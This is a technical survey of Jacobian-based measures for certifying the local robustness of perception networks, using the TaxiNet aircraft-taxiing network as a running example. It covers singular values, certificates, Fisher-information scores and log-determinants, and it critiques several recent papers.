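# Jacobian-Based Measures for Certifying the Local Robustness of Deep Perception Networks

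## Perception networks, Jacobians and the meaning of certification

A perception network is a neural network that maps sensor data to a description of the scene, such as a class, a box around an object, a pose or a depth map. Cars, aircraft and robots use such networks to interpret camera images. Some of these networks change their output when an image changes too little for a person to notice. Ruling this out requires a measure of how strongly the output responds to the input. The most direct measure is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A network is *locally robust* at an image if no change to that image below some size moves the output beyond some tolerance, and a proof of this is a *certificate*. A number computed from the Jacobian at one image does not by itself prove robustness, and most of the technical work is in deriving a certificate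 from it.

### One camera, two numbers

TaxiNet is a network for steering an aircraft along a runway. In the setup of *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a forward-facing camera on the right wing supplies images. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). Boeing supplied the network, and its main requirement was that the network track the centreline to within 1.5 metres. A controller uses the estimates to steer. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) examines, the steering angle is −0.74 times the cross-track estimate minus 0.44 times the heading estimate, so an error in either estimate directly affects the steering. Local robustness concerns how far the two estimates can move when the sensor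 adds a little noise or a thin cloud dims the image.

The image is represented as a list of numbers x, called the *input*. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for the same task whose input is 360 × 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 216,000 numbers. A *perturbation* d is a list of the same length that is added to x entry by entry, and a *norm* measures its size. The *2-norm* is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The *maximum norm* is the largest absolute value of any entry.

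These two norms can rank the same changes differently by size. If the values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 216,000 of them by 1/255, which is one step of an 8-bit image and hardly visible, gives a maximum norm of 0.004 and a 2-norm of 1.82. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. The faint change is therefore the larger of the two in the 2-norm. A claim of robustness means little unless the reader knows which norm and distance it uses.

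A *region* is the set of inputs around x that a claim covers, usually all inputs within distance r of x in a stated norm. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark on the image classifier VGG-16 whose regions allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Testing cannot check every input in such a region. In the maximum norm the region is a box, and for the wing camera the box has 2 to the power of 216,000 corners.

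A classifier outputs a *score* for each class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score, and the decision changes when the margin reaches zero. TaxiNet returns measurements rather than classes, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) creates classes by dividing the cross-track range into five bands of 3.2 metres and the heading range into three. Robustness then becomes a yes-or-no question of whether the class changes, but the answer can be a poor guide to the size of the error. Within the central band, the estimate can drift from −1.6 to +1.6 metres without changing class, which is more than Boeing's whole tolerance, while a tiny change can move an image near the edge of a band into a different class. For measurements, it is often more natural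 to keep the numbers and bound how far they move.

### The first-order expansion and the singular values

The Jacobian enters through the first-order expansion of the network f:

f(x + d) = f(x) + J(x)d + remainder

Here J(x) has one row per output and one column per input, so it is 2 × 216,000 for the wing camera. The entry in row c and column i is the rate at which output c changes with input i. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses this expansion to argue that J governs the stability of a prediction once the perturbation is small enough for the remainder to be negligible, but the derivative at x does not determine how small that is.

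Many perception networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. A *linear region* is a set of inputs on which the network equals a single affine function, so the remainder is zero as long as the perturbed input stays in the region. The ordinary Jacobian does not exist at the kinks between linear regions, so the *Clarke Jacobian* is used there instead. It is the convex hull of the limits of Jacobians at nearby points. For a single ReLU at zero, it contains every slope from 0 to 1.

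An example with two inputs and two outputs shows how J transforms perturbations. Suppose J has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Raising the first input by 1 changes the outputs by (3, 4), which has length 5. Raising the second by 1 changes them by (0, 5), also of length 5. Raising both by 0.71, which keeps the perturbation's length at 1, changes the outputs by (2.12, 6.36), of length 6.71. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.71 produces a change of length only 2.24. The perturbations of length 1 form a circle, which J maps to an ellipse with half-axes 6.71 and 2.24. Testing the inputs one at a time would give 5 twice and miss both the largest and smallest changes.

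The singular value decomposition finds these axes for a matrix of any shape. It factors J as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the perpendicular output directions J sends them to, and the diagonal of Σ holds the stretching factors, called *singular values*. The largest is the *spectral norm*, the greatest first-order amplification of any perturbation in the 2-norm; here it is 6.71. The *log-determinant* is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values and measures the local change of volume. In the example, the ellipse has 6.71 × 2.24 = 15 times the area of the circle, so the log-determinant is ln 15, about 2.71. A matrix with more columns than rows has no determinant, but if J is wide and has full row rank, half of log det(J Jᵀ) gives the same sum.

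The wing camera's Jacobian has two rows, so at most two of its singular values are nonzero. To first order, nearly all of the 216,000 dimensions of possible input change have no effect on the output. The singular values also depend on units. One output is in metres and the other in degrees, so expressing the heading in radians would change the singular values without any change to the network. Before quoting a spectral norm for such outputs, one has to decide how many degrees of error are as bad as one metre.

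For a whole region, the corresponding quantity is the *local Lipschitz constant*, the smallest L such that, for any two inputs in the region, the outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. This constant corresponds to the largest Jacobian norm in the region, with the Clarke Jacobian used where the network is not differentiable (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The spectral norm at x is therefore only a lower bound on it.

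### Four claims that pass for one another

The word "robust" can stand for any of four claims. The table puts each in terms of the taxiing network, with invented numbers.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity score at one input | At this image, the cross-track estimate moves by at most 0.5 m per unit of perturbation, to first order. |
| Estimate over a region | In 10,000 random perturbations within distance r, the estimate never moved by more than 0.4 m. |
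| Sound bound over a region | For every perturbation within distance r, the estimate moves by at most 0.9 m. |
| Statement about operation | On every image met while taxiing, the estimate is within 1.5 m of the truth. |

Only the sound bound is a certificate of local robustness. A *sound bound* comes with a proof that it holds for every input in the region, and the *certified radius* is a distance within which such a proof shows that the decision does not change. (The step from a bound on the Jacobian over a region to a certified radius needs an argument of its own.)

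Sensitivity scores can be useful for comparing models. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) estimates the leading singular values of image encoders to see how many independent directions each one responds to near an image, which is enough for such a comparison. Estimates over a region cover more inputs but can still miss the worst case. CLEVER, a well-known method, samples gradient norms around the input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate their maximum. Luo and colleagues find such estimates scalable and often tight, but note that they give no formal certificate. Sampling can also support a statement about probability. *SAVER* added Gaussian noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline; after 100 metres of taxiing, it could not be within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90% likelihood. This result applies to one noise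 distribution and does not cover every perturbation of a given size.

Verification programs are designed to provide the sound bound. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, a program receives a network, a region and a property, and it may prove the property, produce an input that violates it, or return no verdict. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which suggests how seriously the field takes unsound proofs. Returning no verdict earns nothing and is not evidence that the network is fragile. Even a sound bound depends on assumptions about the computation. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the network runs in floating point, and the organisers concede that this difference can change the result in cases very close to a decision boundary.

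The terms a paper uses do not always show whether its bounds are proved. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) offers "estimates" of the local Lipschitz constant that are proved upper bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its results for deeper layers as sound, although they rely on sampling. It studies attention inside language models and aims to extend observations on a single input to a whole neighbourhood. For deeper layers, it linearises the network with its Jacobian and must then bound the remainder. The paper has a provable bound, but in practice it uses a sampled value multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The sampled value is attractive because it is much smaller, at most 1.33% of the provable bound on a four-layer test network. A search for counterexamples over 450 combinations of input and radius found none. I consider this good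 evidence, but the remainder for an unsampled perturbation may exceed the sampled value, so the results for deeper layers are estimates.

"Certified defense" is just as loose a term. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that it can mean training a network to minimise its worst-case loss, or checking each input during deployment and withholding the prediction if the check fails.

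### What a sound bound leaves open

A certificate does not show that the original output was right. A useless taxiing network that returned zero metres and zero degrees for every image would have a Jacobian of zeros and an unlimited certified radius. Luo and colleagues define the margin once with the true class and once with the predicted class. Only the predicted-class margin can be computed in service, where the true label is unavailable, and it is never negative, even when the network is wrong.

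Because the labels of test images are known, researchers can measure *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a program also proves that the label holds throughout the region. Ladner and colleagues list a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255 per value. The program ran out of time on only 6.58% of the images, so for most of the images in the gap, some permitted change does alter the label.

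Requiring the label to stay the same is not always appropriate. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) consider images that contain two subjects, where either label is defensible and strictly separating the two labels serves no purpose. They propose weaker robustness properties that allow the prediction to switch between certain labels.

The hardest step to justify is the one from a certified region around an image to the network's behaviour in operation. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that TaxiNet is trained on a finite set of images, whereas images on the taxiway vary with light, weather and camera imperfections. Nothing guarantees that a new image lies within distance r of a checked image. *VeriX* (2022), which uses a 27 × 54 grey-scale version of the task, suggests from its results for 5% perturbations that modest brightness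 changes due to weather will not compromise taxiing. This inference assumes that the weather changes no pixel by more than 5%, which only measurements on real images can establish.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) goes much further and concludes that robustness cannot be certified. Any classifier that uses at least two classes has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together, so local robustness must fail somewhere for every r above zero. The conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover single images, because a proof for the region around one image holds whatever happens elsewhere. But the argument does show that successful proofs on test images don't establish robustness for the network as a whole. Checking each image as it arrives avoids this problem, but it requires running the proof in service and having a safe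 fallback when it fails.

Proofs over all possible states exist for small problems. The same competition includes control tasks with two to six state variables, where the region is the entire bounded state space. There is no comparably short description of every image a camera network may receive.

Regulators use "certification" in a different sense. An aviation authority approves a product for a use, based on evidence about the whole system and how its makers developed it. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft components, describes assessing a trained model's correctness and robustness as one step towards such approval. A mathematical certificate can contribute to that step but cannot replace the rest of the approval process.

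Measures built on the Jacobian raise three questions. The first is what the singular values and the log-determinant show about a network. The second is how to compute them for a large network. The Jacobian of VGG-16, with 150,528 inputs and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, has about 150 million entries, more than the network has parameters. The third is how large a disturbance a sound bound can cover. Benchmark regions commonly let each pixel value change by one to eight steps out of 255, but rain or a turn of the camera changes many of them much more.

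## What the singular values at one image show

The wing camera's Jacobian has at most two nonzero singular values, few enough to report both. An image encoder's Jacobian can have hundreds, and researchers usually condense them into a single score. The common scores measure different properties, so the same network can do well on one and badly on another.

### Worst direction, average direction and number of directions

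The spectral norm, 6.71 for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), gives the worst case. It is the relevant measure when an attacker can choose the direction of a small perturbation.

Sensor noise has a random direction, so the *Frobenius norm* is a better guide to its effect than the largest singular value. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If a perturbation of length 1 points in a uniformly random direction among n input dimensions, the root-mean-square change in the output is the Frobenius norm divided by √n. In the example this is 7.07/1.41 = 5, not far below the worst case. The gap is much larger for the wing camera, which has 216,000 inputs and two outputs. With only two outputs, the larger squared singular value is at least half of the total, so the worst direction moves the output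 more than 300 times as far as a typical random one. A network can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation of the same length.

The number of singular values above 1 counts the directions in which a perturbation grows. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) used this count as a coarse measure of instability in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A residual network is a chain of units, each of which adds a correction to its input and then applies a ReLU. Most units have inputs and outputs of the same size and kind, so 1 is a natural threshold between growth and decay. For a network that maps pixel values to distances, that threshold is arbitrary, because switching the output from metres to centimetres changes the count.

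In the ordinary units, Rothauge and colleagues found that a large share of the singular values were at 1. This plateau comes from the skip connection. When they multiplied that connection by a constant, the plateau moved to the constant. Five test images gave nearly the same spectrum, so the number of singular values at 1 depends more on the architecture than on the image.

The count also turned out to be a poor predictor of what an attack does. The same study sent two perturbations of equal size through ResNet-110, one made of random noise and one made by the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack. In the last of the network's three stages the noise shrank, while the adversarial perturbation jumped in size near the end, where fewer singular values exceed 1. The explanation is alignment. If α₁, α₂, … are the components of a perturbation along the right singular vectors, the length of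 the output change is

√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …)

and near the end of the network the adversarial perturbation lay much closer to the direction of the largest singular value than it had before. One large singular value is enough for an attack, however many small ones surround it. Whether other attacks align in the same place is unknown, since the study used only one. Most later defences hold down the largest singular values, though *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines whether the directions with the smallest singular values inside a network are a source of weakness too.

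*Effective rank* measures how evenly the sensitivity is spread over directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* computes it as the participation ratio, (Σσ)²/Σσ², which equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, divide the squared singular values by their sum, take the entropy of the result and exponentiate it. For the singular values 6.71 and 2.24, the participation ratio is 1.60 and the entropic version is 1.38, so effective ranks from different papers are not directly comparable. Neither version changes when J is multiplied by a constant, so a network that is ten times as sensitive in every direction has the same effective rank. Effective rank therefore cannot serve as a robustness score.

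### From a slope to a distance

None of these numbers says how far an image is from a change of decision. For that, the slope has to be set against the margin. Write g(x) for the predicted class's score minus the score of one particular rival. To first order,

g(x + d) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·d

and the decision changes when the right-hand side reaches zero. The shortest d that achieves this points straight down the gradient and has length

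g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a study of how rounding a network's weights shifts its decisions, uses this first-order distance to a pairwise boundary. With more than two classes, one computes the distance for every class other than the predicted one and takes the smallest. The nearest boundary may not be with the second-highest-scoring class, because a lower-scoring class may have a steeper gradient. If the region is a box in the maximum norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length.

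The gradient of g is the difference of two rows of J, so its length is at most √2 times the spectral norm. Suppose the example matrix belongs to a two-class classifier that predicts the second class with a margin of 2. The difference of the rows is (1, 5), which has length 5.10, so the estimated distance is 2/5.10 = 0.39. Using the upper bound of √2 × 6.71 = 9.49 instead gives 0.21. This estimate is more cautious because the spectral norm also includes changes that raise or lower both scores together, which do not affect the decision.

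*Neural Expansion* (2026) includes the remainder, which the estimate leaves out, and derives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in a given direction. The bound is the margin minus the total size of the remainder, all divided by the sum of the absolute first-order changes in the two scores. The remainder is taken at the boundary point, whose location is unknown, so the bound can be computed only if the remainder has already been bounded some other way.

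The effect of this omission can be calculated exactly in one simple case. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) considers two classes drawn from a Gaussian mixture and a network trained with squared error to output −1 or +1. The optimal output at distance r from the boundary is tanh(αr/2), where the constant α depends on how well separated the classes are. The gradient norm is largest on the boundary and falls off on both sides. Dividing the output by its gradient norm gives an estimated distance of sinh(αr)/α. With α = 1, the estimate is 1.18 for an input at a true distance of 1, but 10.0 for an input at a distance of 3. If the network is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the optimal score is αr, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the estimate is exact. The two optimal networks make identical decisions on every input, but comparing their Jacobian norms would suggest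 that they are quite different.

### Choosing how to measure the output

The Jacobian of a given network has different singular values under different choices of distance. Bond and colleagues treat this choice explicitly, although they work with features inside the network and not with pixels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each by a vector called a *token*. A decoder then turns the tokens into a depth map, a camera pose or a class. If v is a small change to the tokens, the squared change in the decoder's output is

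‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

The matrix JᵀJ, called the *pullback metric*, measures the length of a change in the features by its effect on the task. Changes that do not affect the decoder's output have length zero. The metric is local, so it cannot be used to compare two very different images.

When some output errors matter more than others, a positive-definite matrix H can weight them, which changes the metric from JᵀJ to JᵀHJ. Factoring H as LᵀL gives (LJ)ᵀ(LJ), so every score in this section can be computed as before with LJ in place of J.

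The factors in TaxiNet's steering rule are a natural way to weight the two outputs. They are 0.74 for cross-track error and 0.44 for heading error, so one metre of cross-track error has the same effect as 1.68 degrees of heading error. If the steering angle itself is the output, the Jacobian has one row and one singular value. That value measures how sensitive the steering is to changes in the image, but it misses errors in the two estimates that cancel each other, which would still mislead a pilot reading the estimates from a display.

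Bond and colleagues checked how much the weighting matters on VGGT, a network that recovers camera pose and scene geometry from images. For the part of the network that estimates camera pose, they compared the plain metric with one suited to rotations. Token importance rankings were almost identical under the two metrics, with a rank correlation of 0.995. They also report that the share of sensitivity in the leading directions was 0.99 under both, but this is weaker evidence because the pose consists of only nine numbers. J therefore has at most nine nonzero singular values, and at the paper's default of 20 directions the share would be close to 1 under any weighting. The result supports using the plain metric for this one output, but not necessarily for outputs whose parts have very different units.

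The same measurements show that networks differ greatly in how concentrated their sensitivity is. For Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation network, the top 20 directions at an early layer account for 95.6% of the squared sensitivity, and the entropic effective rank is 34. For the class embedding of DINOv2, an image encoder, the top 20 directions account for 33.4%, and the effective rank is 270. The spectral norm describes only the strongest direction, so it leaves out most of the sensitivity of both networks.

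### The Fisher-information score

For a classifier, there is a standard way to measure the distance between outputs. *Softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, build a robustness score on it. For a small perturbation d the divergence is approximately ½dᵀF(x)d, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*:

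F(x) = Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ ∇log pₖᵀ

Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and the gradients are with respect to the image. Working out the gradients of the softmax gives

F(x) = J(x)ᵀ B J(x), with B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where J is the Jacobian of the scores. F is therefore a pullback metric with B as the weighting matrix. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the variance of the Jacobian: if one draws a class at random with the network's own probabilities and takes that class's row of J, then F is the covariance matrix of the row drawn. Like the margin, it ignores changes that raise all scores equally.

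The score for one image is the spectral norm of F, written ‖F‖₂. Over a set of images, the paper reports the mean of ‖F‖₂, which should be lower for a more robust network, and the mean of 1/‖F‖₂, which should be higher. F has as many rows as the image has values, but its rank is at most the number of classes, and methods such as power iteration and Hutchinson estimation exploit this low rank.

Theorem 3 needs a correction. It bounds ‖F‖₂ by the largest value of pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared spectral norm of J. For two equally likely classes, with J the identity, B has 0.25 on its diagonal and −0.25 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 0.5. The norm of F is then 0.5, but the bound is only 0.25. The version in the paper's appendix has an additional factor of 2 and gives 0.5, which matches the norm, so the factor seems to have been left out of the main text.

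From this bound Zhang and colleagues derive a theoretical ranking of architectures. They multiply together bounds for the individual layers and conclude that robustness should tend to rise from DenseNet121 through VGG16 and ResNet18 to the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Then they compute the scores on samples of 500 images and compare them with two attacks. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes repeated small steps that raise the network's loss and keeps the result inside the permitted box; here it takes 20 steps and may change each value by up to 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) looks for a short perturbation that changes the label, also in 20 steps. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack causes an error. These are the results on CIFAR-10, apparently for networks trained to resist CW, since an appendix lists the same norms for such networks:

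| Network | Gradient norm | Mean ‖F‖₂ | Mean 1/‖F‖₂ | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 is best in every column, so the network with the best score is also the most resistant. Its score of 97,685.6 is 784 times that of ResNet18, but PGD still defeats it on more than half of the images. The true share of vulnerable images may be higher, because a 20-step attack can miss perturbations that would succeed.

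ViT-B-16 has a lower mean norm than ResNet18 (0.61 against 0.77) and so should be more robust, but both attacks succeed against it more often, CW by a wide margin (39.39% against 22.97%). The mean of 1/‖F‖₂ does rank the four networks in the same order of robustness as the CW results, but a random ordering would match 1 time in 24, and the PGD results give a different order. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks were trained against a different attack. For judging robustness, that is a reason to give the PGD results more weight, since an attacker will not keep to the method used in training.

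The mean of ‖F‖₂ also ranks the networks in the same order as the plain gradient norm, which takes less computation. On this evidence, the probabilities in F add nothing to the ranking. The results also disagree with the theoretical ranking, which places VGG16 second to last. VGG16 does have the worst mean of 1/‖F‖₂ among networks without adversarial training, at 1.04, but with adversarial training it moves from last place to first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on training, and a bound derived from the architecture can predict little of it.

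Part of the mismatch with PGD may come from the size of the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues enlarge all images to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. If PGD changes each value by 8/255, the perturbation has a 2-norm of 12.2. F describes the effect of very small perturbations, and the same ordering may not hold at this size.

### Why confidence lowers the Fisher score

A score of 97,685.6 is odd for a network whose mean ‖F‖₂ is 0.09, because the reciprocal of 0.09 is about 11. Both figures can be right if a few images have an extremely small norm. A single image among 500 with a norm of 0.00000002 would produce an average that high. A mean of reciprocals varies a lot from sample to sample. The paper lists what seems to be the same CW-trained ResNet18 twice, and its mean norm changes from 0.77 to 0.82 while its mean reciprocal changes from 124.61 to 186.46.

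Such tiny norms arise when softmax saturates. With two classes, F reduces to p(1 − p)∇g∇gᵀ, where p is the probability of the predicted class and g is the margin. Its norm is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient norm. As the margin grows, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. Consider a linear classifier with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 1 at some image, and multiply both of its scores by a constant:

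| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Gradient norm | ‖F‖₂ | 1/‖F‖₂ | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.0011 | 881 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.00000021 | 4,850,000 | 2 |

All three classifiers make the same decision on every input. Yet the classifier in the second row appears five times as fragile as the one in the first row by gradient norm, and about 93 times as robust by Fisher score. Only the ratio of margin to gradient norm stays the same. A network can therefore improve its Fisher score during training by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

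Zhang and colleagues present the dependence on confidence as an advantage and treat a confident prediction as a sign of a stable region. This is correct for the class probabilities but wrong for the decision, as the table shows. F measures the change in the probabilities, which is what matters if a tracking system multiplies them over successive video frames. Saturation probably also explains the VGG16 figure, although the paper gives no values for individual images that would confirm this. The paper attributes the size of ResNet18's score on the MNIST handwritten digits, 24,510.91, to very certain outputs and notes many outliers.

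### When sensitivity is useful

A perception network has to respond to the differences between images that matter, so small singular values alone do not make it good. Pushing the whole Jacobian towards zero removes those responses. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), a penalty on the Frobenius norm strong enough to do this severely degraded performance.

Results on effective rank support the same conclusion. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* tested whether 26 image encoders capture how the parts of a scene are arranged as well as what they are. Each encoder was given a picture of simple shapes and had to pick, from a set of alternatives, the one with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. Effective rank correlated with accuracy (r = 0.69), but measures of how evenly the encoders' outputs fill their space had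 little or no correlation with it (r of 0.11 or less). Barlow Twins, an encoder whose training discourages redundant outputs, had an effective rank of 28.8 and an accuracy of 44.6%. The CLIP encoders, trained to match images with captions, had effective ranks of about 20 and accuracies of about 13%. Among 13 variants of CLIP, effective rank also predicted results on natural photographs (r = 0.69).

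A higher effective rank does not always mean a better encoder. One version of the masked autoencoder MAE has an effective rank of 27.9 but an accuracy of only 18.2%. On noise images, networks with random weights averaged 30.9, compared with 18.4 after training, and training lowered the rank of every encoder. An untrained network responds in many directions because it has not yet learned which ones to ignore. The paper warns against treating effective rank as a general measure of quality. A high effective rank is still compatible with robustness, because the measure does not depend on overall scale and a network can respond weakly in many directions.

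### Comparison and diagnosis

Pointwise scores work best for comparing versions of one network with the same preprocessing, images and output units. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 against CW, its mean Fisher norm fell by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and CW's success rate fell by 68%, from 93.64% to 29.60%. The lower norm reflected the improvement against CW but not the network's remaining vulnerability to PGD, which still succeeded on 86.67% of the images. The scores are less reliable across architectures, as the comparison of ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 shows. A development team would benefit from reporting the ratio of margin to gradient norm alongside any norm that depends on the scale of the network's output scores.

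The singular vectors can be more informative than the singular values. Each right singular vector of the wing camera's Jacobian can be displayed as an image that shows which pixels the position estimate depends on most. These pixels should lie on the runway markings, which a pilot would also use. If they lie on the wing tip or the sky instead, the developers have found a fault that an error rate on test images might not reveal.

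Bond and colleagues apply a similar diagnosis to individual tokens. In DINOv2's class embedding, a few patches carry most of the sensitivity, whereas in Depth Anything V2 it is spread almost evenly over the image. They then trained a small network to predict each token's importance from the leading singular vectors, and used it to choose which tokens to drop to save computation. With half the tokens merged away, the class embedding moved by 2.09 (cosine distance times 100), compared with 3.44 for random choice and 3.82 for the scoring rule of the existing method ToMe. On depth, the Jacobian-based choice was best when half the tokens were removed, but when only 5% were removed it added more error than random choice, 4.88 against 4.59. The small network may be the cause, since on depth its predictions correlated with the true importance at only about 0.20. But dropping a token is also a large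 change, and the paper's error bound has a second-order term for it that the Jacobian does not capture.

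## What the log-determinant shows

The log-determinant measures volume change, which justifies using it to estimate how probable an input is. But it measures robustness poorly, because a network can shrink volume overall while stretching it a great deal in one direction.

### Volume with fewer outputs than inputs

If J is square, a small region around x with volume V maps to a region with volume about |det J| × V. The log-determinant is the logarithm of |det J|.

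If J has more inputs than outputs, one compares volumes within the subspace spanned by its m rows, because J flattens all other directions. A ball of radius 1 in that m-dimensional subspace maps to an ellipsoid whose half-axes are the singular values. The log-determinant D is the logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes:

D = ½ log det(J Jᵀ) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σₘ

For the wing camera, J Jᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the two gradients, one for the cross-track estimate c and one for the heading estimate h, and its other two entries hold their dot product. If θ is the angle between the gradients, then

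D = log(‖∇c‖ ‖∇h‖ sin θ)

Suppose that both gradients have length 5 and are 1 degree apart. D is then −0.83, although a perturbation along their common direction moves the output by 7.07 times its own length. D is low because both estimates respond to nearly the same pattern of pixels, so the low value does not indicate stability. A development team may still want to know about this overlap, since anything that disturbs the pattern will shift both estimates together.

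If the angle shrinks to zero, J loses row rank, the determinant of J Jᵀ becomes zero and D falls to minus infinity. D is also minus infinity at every image for a classifier that outputs softmax probabilities, however well it is trained. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero and the rows of J add up to the zero vector. At least one singular value of J is therefore zero.

One remedy is to use the scores before the softmax. Another is to leave out one class's probability, and the choice of class doesn't affect the result. A third is to add up the logarithms of only the nonzero singular values. If exactly one singular value is zero, this sum exceeds the result of the second remedy by half the logarithm of the number of classes, or 1.15 for ten classes.

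The third remedy makes the measure discontinuous. Singular values of 2 and 0.000001 give a log-determinant of −13.1, but if the second value falls to exactly zero, it drops out of the sum and the result jumps to 0.69. Rounding errors seldom leave a singular value at exactly zero, so the programmer has to choose a threshold below which a value counts as zero, and the score depends on that choice.

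Adding a small constant ε to the diagonal of J Jᵀ avoids both the infinity and the jump:

½ log det(J Jᵀ + εI) = ½ [log(σ₁² + ε) + … + log(σₘ² + ε)]

Adding ε hardly changes the terms for singular values well above √ε, but each zero singular value now contributes ½ log ε, which is −6.9 if ε is 10⁻⁶ and −13.8 if it is 10⁻¹². For softmax outputs, one such term appears at every image, so it does not affect the ranking. But if images differ in how many of their singular values lie below √ε, the comparison may depend mostly on ε. Changing the output units also requires rescaling ε.

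### The log-determinant as a certificate

The table compares four Jacobians with two inputs and two outputs. Its last column anticipates a bound derived below.

| Rows of J | Log-determinant D | Spectral norm | exp(D/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | −4.61 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (100, 0) and (0, 0.0001) | −4.61 | 100 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) and (100, 1) | 0 | 100.01 | 1 |
| (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 2.71 | 6.71 | 3.87 |

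The first two matrices have the same determinant, 0.01, but one shrinks every perturbation to a tenth of its length, while the other multiplies changes in the first input by 100 and shrinks changes in the second almost to zero. The matrix with the highest log-determinant is far from the most sensitive of the four.

A small Jacobian determinant does not guarantee that a small input change will hardly affect the output. An online introduction to Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large Jacobians during training, claimed in August 2019 that it does, and that a large determinant indicates instability. A reader objected that the change in output can still be arbitrarily large if changes in some other direction have a small enough effect. The Frobenius norm cannot miss a large change in this way, because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The author agreed with the reader and suggested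 that this is why the method penalises the Frobenius norm, adding that a determinant also requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs, which networks typically don't have.

Matrices like the third one in the table occur in working networks. An *additive coupling block* splits its input into two parts, copies the first part and adds a function t of the first part to the second. Its Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1 whatever t is. If t has slope 100, the block amplifies some perturbations a hundredfold. A network made only of such blocks has a log-determinant of zero at every image, however it is trained, so the log-determinant contains no information about the network's stability.

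The objection leaves one half of the original claim standing. None of the m singular values exceeds the largest, so D is at most m log σ₁, and therefore

σ₁ ≥ exp(D/m)

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the singular values, so a high log-determinant proves that some small perturbation is amplified by at least that factor. The mean is also a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of any region around x. A high log-determinant does not prove that the decision is fragile, because the amplified perturbation may raise all the scores together. For a given D, the bound also weakens as outputs are added, because D is divided by the number of outputs. With 512 outputs, D must exceed 1,179 to prove a tenfold amplification.

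An upper bound requires a lower bound on the smallest singular value as well. If every singular value is at least s > 0, the other m − 1 contribute at least (m − 1) log s to D, which gives

σ₁ ≤ exp(D) / sᵐ⁻¹

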